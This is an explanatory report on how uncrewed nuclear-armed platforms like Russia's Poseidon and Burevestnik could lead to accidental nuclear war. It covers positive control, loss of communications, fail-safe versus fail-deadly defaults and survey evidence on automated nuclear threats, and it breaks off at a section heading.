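# Accidental Nuclear War from Nuclear Weapons on Uninhabited Platforms

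## What uninhabited nuclear platforms are and how a machine could decide on nuclear use

An uninhabited nuclear platform is a craft that carries a nuclear weapon but no people. It could be an aircraft, a submersible or a surface vessel. Its owners can send it out, keep it waiting and, in most designs, bring it back. Operators may steer it by radio, onboard software may steer it, or both may share control. An accidental nuclear war from such a craft would be a war that nobody chose and that began because a part broke, a program had a bug or the craft lost radio contact.

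Nuclear-armed bombers and submarines have historically carried crews. The crew steers and is close to the weapon. It can refuse an order, question a strange one, or disable a bomb that shows a fault. An uninhabited platform has no crew on board, so those jobs fall to a radio link, a computer and people who may be thousands of kilometres away.

Nuclear forces have used automation for decades, in early warning, in targeting and in the flight of every ballistic missile, but people have kept the final decision. Herbert Lin wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* in 2025 that there had been no serious proposal to let a computer decide to launch. In every known arrangement, a national leader gives the order and a human chain of command passes it down. Here, a machine decision means any step towards nuclear use that no person ordered at the time. Even a very simple machine can take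 such a step, without holding the launch codes.

### Why a patrol differs from a missile flight

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes launch platforms from delivery vehicles. A launch platform is what launches the nuclear weapon, such as a submarine, a bomber, a missile silo with its control centre, or a vehicle that raises and fires a missile. A delivery vehicle is the missile, bomb or torpedo that carries the warhead to its target, and it is not expected to return. Usage varies (Lin counts aeroplanes as delivery vehicles), but an aircraft that can return with its bomb still aboard fits better with the platforms.

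An intercontinental ballistic missile also has nobody aboard, and after launch it navigates to its target without help. Hasik and Rizzo's *Does the Long-Range Strike Bomber need nuclear capability* reports a remark by General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, that ballistic missiles have no crews, yet the United States trusts them with nuclear weapons. This comparison raises the question of why a bomber without a pilot should be a concern.

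A missile flies after a human has ordered the attack, so its automation carries out a decision someone has already made. An uninhabited craft may patrol with its weapon for hours or days before anyone has made that decision, and on nearly every patrol no one ever will. Discover's *Report Tells Pentagon to Beware Nuclear Drone Bombers* describes an uninhabited bomber in a holding pattern during a crisis, where human control would depend on trustworthy onboard software and reliable communications with people on the ground. A missile in a silo also needs both, but it waits underground in its own country.

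Supporters of uninhabited bombers see the same open interval as an advantage. Adam Lowther, an Air Force researcher, proposed a pilotless nuclear bomber in Armed Forces Journal's *Unmanned and nuclear* (2009) and noted that, unlike an intercontinental missile, it could be recalled until it released its weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019) similarly says that a craft that can come back gives leaders more time to decide and perhaps a chance to change their minds. This is a real benefit as long as the recall order can get through and the craft can obey it.

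A one-way weapon that can wait before striking is hard to classify as either a platform or a delivery vehicle. Russia's Poseidon, which writers have called both a long-range torpedo and an unmanned submarine, is roughly such a borderline case. Horowitz and colleagues observe that if a delivery vehicle can loiter before anyone authorises a strike, its launch does not necessarily mean that an attack is under way. The risk of accident therefore depends more on whether a vehicle can wait with a live weapon than on whether it can return.

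### Positive control and the always/never dilemma

Positive control means that a nuclear weapon can be used only after a deliberate act by an authorised person. It is one part of nuclear surety. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, summarises surety as weapons that are "safe, secure, and under positive control".

In this vocabulary, safety and reliability are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a weapon will work as its designers intended, while safety concerns the ways it can fail. Under American requirements, a weapon must stay safe in an accident whether or not a human intervenes. An engineer can improve one property while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse.

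Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use and must never work otherwise. The tension between these demands is called the always/never dilemma. Horowitz and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who judged it effectively impossible to meet both. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* points out that weapons kept apart from the command system and locked against unauthorised launch are more likely to be destroyed or disabled in a crisis. The same paper uses the film *Dr. Strangelove* to illustrate the opposite error of guarding too little against unauthorised use. In the film, the Soviets build a doomsday device that will retaliate automatically, the Americans leave too much authority with an unbalanced commander, and the result is an unauthorised attack.

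Official standards leave room for failure. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the directive that governs American practice, calls for measures to prevent the inadvertent arming, launching or releasing of a nuclear weapon. Its glossary defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance that it will not occur. The directive also treats arming, launching and releasing as separate acts. Arming readies the weapon so that a fuzing signal will operate its firing system, while launching sends a missile away from its site. Pre-arming comes before both and sets up the weapon so that a later act will start the sequence leading to a detonation. A machine could take only one of these steps, and that would still count as a step towards nuclear use.

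### The delegation argument

Horowitz and colleagues argue that when a state sends an uninhabited launch platform on patrol, its policymakers have in effect delegated the decision to start nuclear war to some combination of the platform's communications links and its onboard automation.

Once an uninhabited craft carries a nuclear weapon away from base, perhaps to somewhere close to a target, nobody is aboard to control the weapon physically. Whether it stays unused depends on which signals reach the craft and how its software responds to those signals or to their absence. Designers can encrypt the links and program the craft to fly home if communications fail, but Horowitz and colleagues argue that such measures cannot always guarantee control. They point to the RQ-170, an American stealth drone that crashed in Iran in 2011 and left sensitive technology in Iranian hands. With a nuclear weapon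 aboard, a similar failure could mean a lost warhead and a diplomatic crisis. At worst, they write, it could lead nations toward nuclear escalation.

They add that an intruder might take over an uninhabited craft through its communication links or maintenance software, with nobody on board to shut it down. Cutting the links would remove one of those routes, but operators could then no longer recall the craft.

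The RQ-170 is good evidence that a technically advanced state can lose an uninhabited aircraft over hostile ground, but it is not evidence of an aircraft moving towards an attack. The phrase "delegated the decision" is also too strong for some designs. American warheads will not work without a coded signal of human intent, which, according to the Department of Defense, a person must enter and the weapon cannot store. A craft carrying such a warhead could stray, crash or cross a border, but this would not supply the code the warhead needs to work.

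But the safeguard is harder to keep without a crew. The signal would have to reach the warhead by radio and through the craft's electronics, and a state that wanted its craft to strike even after losing contact would have a reason to keep the code on board. The amount of the decision that a state hands to a craft on patrol therefore depends on the design, and can range from very little to nearly all of it.

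Three years before the joint paper, Alexander Velez-Green accepted in *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016) that states can and should automate a great deal, but he made an exception for nuclear bombers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, republished the piece in part.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military automation describe the human's role by its place in a loop. A human in the loop must give a positive input before the machine takes a given step. A human on the loop supervises and can intervene, but the machine proceeds if the human does nothing. With the human out of the loop, the machine runs unsupervised, at least for a time. SIPRI calls these arrangements semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous.

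The distinction has long influenced the debate about nuclear drones. Lowther reported that many aviators wanted a "man in the loop" for nuclear missions because a crewed bomber seemed to offer more accountability and moral certainty. They considered a "man on the loop" insufficient, and Lowther applied that term to all unmanned aircraft. His usage is looser than the definitions above, under which a remote operator who must approve each weapon release is in the loop.

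These labels describe how a system operates when it is working properly. If the link to the remote operator drops, the same craft, running the same software, has nobody in the loop. Even when the link works, automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can weaken the safeguard. An operator who approves whatever appears on the screen still counts as being in the loop but adds little protection.

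### Decisions by rule, by default and by fault

A machine can take a step towards nuclear use by rule, by default or by fault. These three categories are this report's own rather than standard in the literature, and they are the ones used in the sections that follow.

In a decision by rule, the software attacks when conditions set by its programmers arise. Suppose an uninhabited bomber carries an instruction to strike a stored target if its sensors register a nuclear explosion at its home base. If the sensors register one, the bomber attacks, as its designers intended. But the designers chose that rule months or years earlier, for a situation they could only imagine, and the sensors may be wrong.

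In a decision by default, the software acts because it has lost contact and received no instruction. For example, a craft might receive no signal for six hours and continue the last mission stored in its memory. An enemy may have destroyed the government, or ice may have formed on an antenna, and the software cannot always distinguish the two. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it does nothing harmful when it breaks down or loses contact, and fail-deadly if it moves towards attack. Programmers can give the same aircraft either default with a few lines of code.

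In a decision by fault, a broken part or a bug causes an act that nobody designed the machine to take. For example, damaged wiring could send current to a bomb rack and release the weapon. This is a decision only in a loose sense, but the term is useful because an adversary may be unable to tell whether a short circuit or an order caused the release.

Real systems can combine the three. The best-known case is Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after a surprise attack, although accounts of it differ and some former officials said that it never entered service. In the version that Horowitz and colleagues describe, based on interviews with former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on during a crisis, and its sensors would then look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system would check for communications with the General Staff. If no order to halt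 came within a set time, somewhere between fifteen minutes and an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker. The system would therefore apply a rule when it detected an explosion and a default when no halt order came. Together these would determine who made the final choice, but humans would still make it.

A default can also make a fault much worse. After the Cold War, Russia reportedly took its missiles off their wartime targets in the United States but programmed them to return to those targets if they launched without a flight plan. A missile launched by accident, which might otherwise have landed somewhere harmless, would then fly to its wartime target.

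### Rule-based and learned software

Rule-based software can make decisions without modern artificial intelligence by following if-then instructions that people wrote by hand. Airliner autopilots have relied on it for decades. It tends to do well in predictable settings and badly in situations its programmers did not foresee. An engineer can, in principle, read the code and trace how an input led to an output.

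Learned software comes from machine learning, in which a program adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples in its training data. SIPRI illustrates the appeal with pictures of cats and dogs, which a learning system can work out how to tell apart even though people find it hard to state the difference mathematically. But Lin explains that everything such a system has learned is stored in those numbers, and people generally cannot work out the system's rules by inspecting them.

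In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues thought learned systems were too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, and they expected cautious governments not to use them that way. They therefore had mainly rule-based software in mind, and their argument about delegation applies to it. One machine can also combine the two types. For example, it might follow the hand-written rule "attack if a nuclear explosion has occurred" but use a learned program to determine whether one has. Nobody could fully predict when the rule would apply, even though anyone could read it.

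### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

A machine's decision leads to war only if states respond to it. Strategists distinguish two ways a state can escalate a conflict without meaning to. Accidental escalation is an act the state did not intend, caused by malfunction, human error or loss of control. In inadvertent escalation, the state intends the act but does not know that it crosses an adversary's red line.

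The same patrol could cause either inadvertent or accidental escalation. A government might order an uninhabited bomber to circle near a rival's coast as a show of resolve, unaware that the rival treats any nuclear-armed aircraft within a certain distance as the start of an attack. The resulting escalation would be inadvertent. It would be accidental if the government had chosen a safe distance but a navigation fault carried the bomber across the line. In both cases, the rival's radar operators would see the same aircraft in the same place. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, but they note that accidents have raised tensions between countries many times.

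## Listing the weapons that carry this risk, and why states want them

No state has publicly put an uninhabited nuclear patrol craft into service. As of late 2026, the closest candidates are two Russian weapons still in testing, the Poseidon underwater drone and the Burevestnik cruise missile, and a North Korean underwater drone, the Haeil. The American B-21 bomber is on the list because its planners once provided for flying it without a crew. The list also includes a Russian uncrewed bomber, based on one general's forecast, and a Russian nuclear weapon in orbit, based on an American allegation.

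Much of the evidence comes from governments that want their weapons to frighten people, so the last column separates what outsiders have confirmed from what officials have only claimed. "Unknown" means there is no good public evidence either way.

| Weapon | Anyone aboard? | Can it wait on station? | Can operators recall it? | What does it decide alone? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
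| Poseidon (Russia) | No, but a crewed submarine carries it to sea | A Russian expert says so | Unknown | Its steering, perhaps evasion; no evidence that it picks targets | Confirmed: in development, first purpose-built submarine afloat. Claimed: reactor run at sea in October 2025 |
| Burevestnik (Russia) | No | In theory, for days or weeks | Unknown | Its navigation, perhaps changes of route | Confirmed: a long test flight in October 2025. Claimed: 14,000 km in 15 hours |
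| Haeil (North Korea) | No | Claimed cruises of up to 71 hours | Unknown | Its navigation | Claimed: several tests in 2023 and 2024 |
| B-21 (United States) | Yes, as the Air Force plans to use it | Yes, as long as the crew can last | Yes | Nothing about nuclear release | Confirmed: flying since 2023 |
| Uncrewed bomber (Russia) | No | Yes, if built | Yes, if built | Undecided | Speculation: a forecast for the 2040s |
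| Nuclear weapon in orbit (Russia) | No | Yes, by its nature | Not in the ordinary sense | Unknown | Alleged by the United States, denied by Russia |

### Poseidon

Vladimir Putin confirmed in March 2018 that Russia was developing a nuclear-powered unmanned underwater vehicle with a very large nuclear warhead. He presented it as an answer to American missile defences and said it was meant for use against aircraft carrier groups and coastal targets. The Pentagon had described the same weapon in its nuclear policy review that year, so its existence is not in doubt, though its performance is less certain. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives a length of 24 metres, a reported range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. Russian accounts put the top speed at 60 to 70 knots, while the Pentagon has estimated about 56.

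In late October 2025 Putin announced a successful test of the drone. According to the statement Nilsen quotes, a submarine launched the drone on its booster engine, and the drone's reactor then started for the first time and ran for an unspecified period. This official claim is fairly modest, because a reactor that has run for a while in the Arctic is still far from one that can drive a weapon across an ocean.

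Poseidon goes to sea inside a crewed submarine. The *Belgorod*, a large special-purpose boat, has carried it into Arctic waters for testing. The *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine Russia has designed to carry Poseidon, can reportedly hold six. Construction began in July 2014 and the navy expected the boat in 2020, but the shipyard didn't launch it until 1 November 2025. Russian military blogs reported that it first put to sea on 17 August 2026, but neither the shipyard nor Russian state media had confirmed the voyage when Nilsen wrote about it a day later. Russia is building a second boat of the class, the *Orenburg*.

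Putin said in July 2026 that Russia was working to finish Poseidon and put it on combat duty, according to *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队* (2026), a report from the Chinese-language service of the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). In the same report, the head of a Russian association that supports the fleet says that Poseidon's carrier submarine, the *Khabarovsk*, will join the navy soon. Independent Russian experts are more cautious and guess that the first drones will go on duty before 2030.

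That guess appears in 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese digest of an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. The claim in the digest that matters most for accidents comes from Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert, who told Izvestia that Poseidon can lie motionless in the ocean on combat duty and start its mission as soon as it receives a signal. Horowitz and colleagues also cite a report that Russia has developed a launcher that would sit on the seabed.

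If either account is right, a live thermonuclear weapon could spend weeks in the sea with nobody near it, waiting for one message. Otherwise, sailors stay close to the weapon until somebody orders its launch, and Poseidon is a torpedo with an unusually long range. There is some reason to doubt Boltenkov's account, because other experts in the same digest expect Russia to build more submarines of the *Khabarovsk* type so that at least one is always at sea on duty. Russia would have less need for this if its drones could stay on duty by themselves.

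Sources also disagree about how autonomous Poseidon is on its way to a target. A Russian source suggested in 2016 that it might use artificial intelligence to evade anti-submarine forces. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton disagreed and expected it to follow simple routes because they would be reliable. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that the drone could choose its own target.

### Burevestnik

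Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a nuclear warhead and a small reactor in place of most of its fuel. Russia revealed it in March 2018 together with Poseidon. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (Hecla and Kemp, 2026) is the most careful public account of how it works. The two Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers measured the missile in Russian videos by comparing it with objects of known size, such as a fire extinguisher and a workbench. They then modelled the drag on a body of that shape and the engine that could overcome it. They found that the missile is subsonic and about 9.5 metres long, and that its engine is probably a turbojet that draws air directly through the reactor core and expels it to produce thrust.

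The missile has made one long flight, on 21 October 2025. Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026), a report by NPR, describes the missile rising from a Russian Arctic island, turning and flying loops for hours. Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin that it had flown for about 15 hours and covered 14,000 kilometres. The defence ministry released no footage. Norwegian security officials later confirmed that the missile had been tested and had flown much longer than before, but they gave no distance.

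Gerasimov's figures imply an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, close to the cruising speed of about 925 in the MIT modelling, so the claimed flight is physically reasonable. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Hecla and Kemp knew of the claim when they published eight months later.

The reactor should allow Burevestnik to fly for days or weeks. Hecla and Kemp write that it could, in theory, loiter, map an enemy's air defences and attack from an unexpected direction. They add that informal remarks by people close to the Russian military suggest it may be able to change route by itself when it meets defences. Nobody has said publicly whether operators could call it off in flight. If they did, the missile would presumably crash into the sea with its radioactive engine, since nothing suggests that it can land.

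The engine's radioactive exhaust is a practical reason to avoid long peacetime patrols. Hecla and Kemp calculate that the engine produces more than 5 terabecquerels of radioactive gas for every megawatt-hour (a terabecquerel is a trillion atomic decays a second). At their estimated cruising power of 4.3 megawatts, a 15-hour flight would release more than 300 terabecquerels. A state that kept such missiles circling for weeks would contaminate the air along their routes and might reveal where they were. It would be more likely to launch them in a crisis, when it no longer cared about contamination or detection and when a stray missile would do the most political harm.

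Burevestnik is still unfinished, although Putin declared its testing complete in October 2025 and ordered work on the sites that will house it. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reports that the missile had gone through at least 13 tests by 2019, of which Western analysts counted two as partial successes. Observers commonly link it to a fatal explosion at Nyonoksa in 2019. In late August 2026, Russia moved both of its aircraft for tracking missile flights to the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. The Norwegian analyst Thord Are Iversen told The Insider that everything seemed to be in place for more flights. He knew of no monitoring network that had detected radiation after earlier flights, but cautioned that wind affects what the instruments can detect.

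### Haeil

North Korean state media announced the Haeil ("tsunami") underwater drone in March 2023. They said it had cruised underwater for more than 59 hours before setting off a test warhead, and that it could be launched from a coast, from a port or from behind a towing ship. A month later they claimed that a second version had run for 71 hours, and in January 2024 they reported testing another version. South Korea's military thought the early claims were exaggerated and possibly invented.

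North Korea describes Haeil as a one-way weapon to be sent towards a harbour or a fleet. That makes it a delivery vehicle, though it takes days to make a trip that a missile makes in minutes. No outsider has shown that it carries a working nuclear warhead or that anyone could stop it on the way.

### The B-21 and the Russian uncrewed bomber

The B-21 Raider is the American successor to older nuclear bombers. When Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, announced the programme in 2011, he said the aircraft would have the option of remote piloting. This led to the description "optionally manned", which set off much of the debate about nuclear drones.

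The US Air Force has since shown little interest in using the option for nuclear missions. In its 2013 plan for remotely piloted aircraft, it said that a nuclear strike might not be technically feasible without new safeguards, and that it might not consider such missions even with them. General Robin Rand, who commanded the American bomber force, said in 2016 that he was planning on a crewed B-21. He liked having "the man in the loop", especially on an aircraft that carries both conventional and nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that a remotely operated nuclear B-21 is very unlikely, but note that the United States had not formally ruled it out. The aircraft first flew in 2023, and the officials who stated these preferences have since left their posts, so a later commander could choose differently.

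There is much less evidence about Russia. A lieutenant general of the Russian Air Force said in 2012 that Russia could field an uninhabited nuclear bomber in the 2040s. A forecast that far ahead does not show that Russia has a programme, but it does show that a senior officer felt able to discuss the idea in public at about the time his American counterparts were backing away from it.

### A nuclear weapon in orbit

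In February 2024 the White House said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, and American officials later told Congress that it would carry a nuclear device. They also said that Russia had not yet deployed it. Putin denied that Russia intended to put nuclear weapons in space. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists the weapon among the systems Russia is developing, but the evidence behind the allegation remains secret.

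The nuclear-armed satellite, if it exists, would be the clearest example of a nuclear weapon deployed with nobody beside it. It would be in position from the day it reached orbit, its owners would control it entirely by radio, and no technician could go up to inspect a fault. An accidental detonation would not directly kill anyone on the ground, but it could destroy hundreds of satellites, perhaps including some that detect missile launches.

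### Which of these can patrol

A patrol platform carries its weapon out before anyone has decided to use it. Of the six entries, only the B-21 has been built to do this, and it has a crew. The Russian bomber and the orbital weapon would be uncrewed patrol platforms, though the orbital weapon could not return.

Based on the confirmed evidence, Poseidon, Burevestnik and Haeil are delivery vehicles: a human orders the attack, and the weapon then takes an unusually long time to carry it out. Because the two Russian weapons, Poseidon and Burevestnik, have reactors, a government could instead launch them first and decide later whether to attack. This would require a decision about when to launch, a way to send the weapon a signal, and code that determines what the weapon does if no signal arrives, but no new hardware that an outsider could see.

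Some reported projects fall outside the list. For example, Horowitz and colleagues mention a suggestion that North Korea might use drones to scatter radioactive material over South Korea. Losing control of such a drone would be terrible, but it would not carry a nuclear explosive.

### Survival and endurance

Governments that consider such weapons mostly worry about losing their second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Bombers are much easier to destroy on a runway than in the air, so keeping some airborne at all times protects against a surprise attack, but crews get tired. Horowitz and colleagues report that the longest B-2 missions lasted about 40 hours, while uninhabited aircraft have flown for 80. They expect that an uninhabited bomber could stay up for several days with refuelling, until it ran short of engine oil or something broke.

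The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of having no crew, because the 80-hour flight was by the Orion, a slow surveillance drone, while the B-2 is a heavy bomber built to get through air defences. Endurance depends on the aircraft as well as on who is aboard. The record for any refuelled aeroplane is 64 days, set in 1958 by a small Cessna with two men in it, though by the second month they were probably in no condition to operate a nuclear bomber.

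Longer flights would also let a government show resolve by keeping an armed drone near a rival's border for days, and the drone would be closer to its targets if the order came. For a poorer nuclear state, a drone might be a cheaper way to gain range than a crewed bomber. But Horowitz and colleagues point out that a cheap drone is easier to shoot down and so does less to protect the state's second-strike capability.

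Russia's interest in Poseidon and Burevestnik comes from a somewhat different fear, that the United States could destroy many Russian missiles with long-range conventional weapons and then intercept the rest. Poseidon, a torpedo, can pass under missile defences, and Burevestnik, a cruise missile of unlimited range, can go around them. The need to evade defences explains why these weapons have reactors better than it explains why they have no crew. Both make a one-way trip, and nobody could sit near an unshielded reactor.

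Poseidon and Burevestnik probably add little to Russia's second-strike capability. Horowitz and colleagues rate Poseidon's contribution as marginal because it can reach only coasts and ships, not inland command centres and missile fields. They say it would matter more against a country whose important targets lie near the sea. Hecla told NPR that militaries routinely shoot down cruise missiles and that Burevestnik should not be much harder to hit. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College who was not involved in the MIT study, called it "kind of useless".

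### Distrust of one's own officers

A ruler who fears a coup has a reason to keep nuclear weapons out of the hands of pilots and captains. Automation would let a small group of trusted people control the arsenal, which Horowitz and colleagues think could appeal especially to a regime that suspects its own military elite. Human crews are a safeguard because they can refuse a mistaken order, but such a ruler would also see them as a threat because they could disobey during a coup.

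The inventory offers little support for this motive so far. Russia plans to put six Poseidons at a time on a submarine under the control of naval officers, which it would be unlikely to do if it distrusted them. North Korea is a more plausible case, because a small unit could launch Haeil from the shore, but no public evidence connects the drone with fear of a coup. A ruler's gain would also be limited, because the ruler would have to trust the people who write the software and maintain the craft instead.

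### Coercion

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two climbers roped together on a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can edge towards the drop until the risk of a slip frightens the other into giving way. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The equivalent there is for a driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window.

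Automation might serve as that gesture. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, reason that a leader may hesitate to carry out a suicidal threat, whereas a computer will carry it out unless it is programmed to weigh the consequences. They tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Every participant read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 in which Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Participants then read a version in which he explicitly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does so. In one form of the explicit threat, humans decide whether to launch. In the other, an artificial intelligence system will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect the NATO attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has switched it on.

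The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each form of the explicit threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and used milder wording that left out a sentence saying a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, had 117 Members of Parliament, who read both forms in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the same threat under human control.

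| | Public, first experiment | Public, second experiment | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed it, against 10.9% | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

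The public therefore found the automated threat more believable and also more likely to go wrong. The MPs found it neither more believable nor more likely to go wrong, but they still became more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved and so preferred to avoid the worst case, or that they may have thought they could justify a retreat to voters more easily by blaming a doomsday computer. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

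On accidents, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians have more faith than the public in the testing a state would do before switching such a system on. The raw numbers also allow a gloomier reading. The MPs put the chance of mistaken nuclear use at about 28% with automation and 26% without it, so they may have thought the automated system unsafe but Putin's forces almost as likely to make the mistake under human control.

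Most of the effect came from making the threat explicit. In the first experiment, 35% of participants thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit one, whether automated or not. Explicit threats also worsened the British public's view of Russia and raised support for defence spending. Automating the threat did not significantly strengthen either reaction. A leader who had already decided to make an open nuclear threat would therefore face little additional backlash of this kind for automating it.

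These results apply to uninhabited platforms only by analogy. Participants judged a computer-run launch system, not an armed drone, and were told that two intelligence services had confirmed it was real. A real government would have trouble proving that its system existed. Horowitz and colleagues compare an automated threat that an enemy cannot verify to a driver who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window. An armed drone on patrol is easier to see than software in a bunker, but a rival could not tell whether its owners could still stop it. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the shifts in opinion "meaningful but modest", expect most leaders to avoid automating nuclear use, and warn that states may bluff about having done so.

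The coercive motive is still the most troubling of the four for accident risk. A state that wants uninhabited weapons for survival or endurance has every reason to make them as safe as it can, but one that wants to frighten a rival gains something if the rival believes the weapons could malfunction. It may therefore be slow to publicize, or even install, safeguards against malfunction.

### Do insecure states take more risk?

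Horowitz and colleagues argue that states are more willing to accept risky automation when they feel less secure. A government that is confident its existing forces would survive an attack has little to gain from an uninhabited bomber, which could cause an accident. But a government may accept that risk if it doubts that it could retaliate at all, because that seems the bigger problem. Schwartz and Horowitz extend the argument to states losing a conventional war.

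At first sight the inventory fits this explanation. The United States, which has the most survivable submarines and the most money, keeps a crew in its bomber. Russia, which fears American missile defences, and North Korea, which has a small arsenal, account for all the other weapons in it. American history fits the explanation too. In the early 1960s the United States tested engines for a nuclear-powered cruise missile in Project Pluto. The engines worked, but according to Hecla and Kemp, Congress could not see a clear military purpose for them, and the project ended.

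Insecurity only partly explains which states are on the list. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials fear a sudden disarming strike and worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, yet China has no known uninhabited nuclear weapon of this kind. Its researchers have published most of the recent papers on uncrewed nuclear-powered aircraft, but Hecla and Kemp found only computer studies. Pakistan, which faces a rival with stronger conventional forces, is also missing from the list.

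Russia is also an awkward example of insecurity, since it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. How insecure its leaders feel may matter more, but that argument is circular if the main evidence for the feeling is that they build strange weapons. The dates of the programmes provide some independent evidence. Russian media trace Burevestnik to 2001, the year the United States announced that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defences. Preliminary work on what became Poseidon dates to the late 1980s or early 1990s, well before that announcement but after Ronald Reagan announced his own missile defence plan in 1983.

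Hecla suspects that somebody in Russia's nuclear industry may simply have gained influence with Putin, or that the Burevestnik reactor is a step towards surveillance drones and power sources in space. Either would explain the money spent on a weapon of doubtful use better than fear of a first strike does. Insecurity probably makes a government more willing to listen to proposals for new weapons without determining which ones it buys.

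On the confirmed evidence, even Russia has not put a nuclear-armed uninhabited platform on patrol. It keeps Poseidon inside crewed submarines until launch, and it has flown Burevestnik only in tests. If Horowitz and colleagues are right, this restraint depends on Russia's confidence that its submarines would survive an attack, and it could lose that confidence in the first days of a war.

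## Tracing who decides at each moment of a patrol

Suppose a government flies an uncrewed jet bomber on a 72-hour patrol over international waters, about 1,000 kilometres from a rival's coast. The aircraft carries one nuclear bomb, cruises at 900 kilometres an hour and refuels in the air. Nine teams of operators at a ground station supervise it by satellite in successive eight-hour shifts. No state is known to have such an aircraft, but following it through one patrol makes it easier to see who decides what.

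### From take-off to recall

People make every decision before departure. A national leader, or a commander acting for one, orders the patrol. Ground staff load the bomb, and planners write the mission file, which holds the route, the areas the aircraft must stay out of, perhaps a target, and instructions for a loss of contact. On a crewed bomber, the pilots would read the same plan and check the aircraft and the weapon, and they could refuse to take off. They could also leave many questions to settle during the flight. Without a crew, the planners have to answer those questions before the three-day patrol begins, without knowing what will happen during it.

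Nearly all of the patrol is waiting. The flight software holds the aircraft on its circuit while the operators watch the instruments, and the most important decisions concern faults. A crew with a failing engine can turn back, divert to an allied airfield or fly on. On an uncrewed aircraft, the planners may have stored the choice beforehand. *UAS Contingency Management* (Fern, Rorie and Shively, about 2013), a study of drone emergencies, modelled one such procedure then in use. When the oil pressure fell suddenly, the simulated drone immediately began descending towards a preset emergency site. That is sensible for a surveillance drone over California, but the planners of a nuclear patrol would need a site where their government could accept a nuclear weapon arriving unannounced. Over most of an ocean, no such site is within reach.

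An order to attack reaches a crewed bomber as a coded message. Crew members decode it and act only if it matches secret material they carry. On an uncrewed aircraft, either the ground operators authenticate the order and then command the aircraft, or the aircraft's computer checks the message directly, which would still work if an attack had destroyed the ground station. A computer is better than a tired officer at spotting a wrong digit, but a code check establishes only that the sender had the right key, so an order sent by mistake with that key would pass.

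An order can also outlast the people who sent it. Horowitz and colleagues describe an American system, introduced in 1968, for transmitting emergency messages to nuclear forces. A person had to start it, but it could then deliver the message even if an attack had destroyed the command centres. By then there might be nobody left to cancel the order. A crew that found the order strange might try to confirm it through another channel, but a computer would do so only if someone had programmed it to.

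Crew members also arm and release the bomb. They unlock it with a code, consent by operating switches, and can stop at any point until it falls. On the uncrewed bomber, designers choose how many of these acts need a new signal from the ground. If arming and release each need one, a single false command does less harm, but if the link fails after arming, the aircraft is left carrying an armed bomb it is not authorised to drop. If one signal authorises everything, both legitimate and mistaken attacks are more likely to go through. The navigation computer then takes the last step, releasing the bomb when its estimate of the aircraft's position matches the stored target, whereas a crew that doubted its position could delay the release and check.

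An aircraft can be recalled until it releases its weapon. During the Cold War, American bombers sent towards the Soviet Union on a warning flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a positive order to continue, so their return did not depend on a recall message getting through. Programmers could give an uninhabited aircraft exactly the same rule, and it would probably be the most valuable safeguard in its software. A human crew, however, could also turn back without orders if they heard on an ordinary news broadcast that the crisis had ended, and explain their decision later.

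### When the link drops

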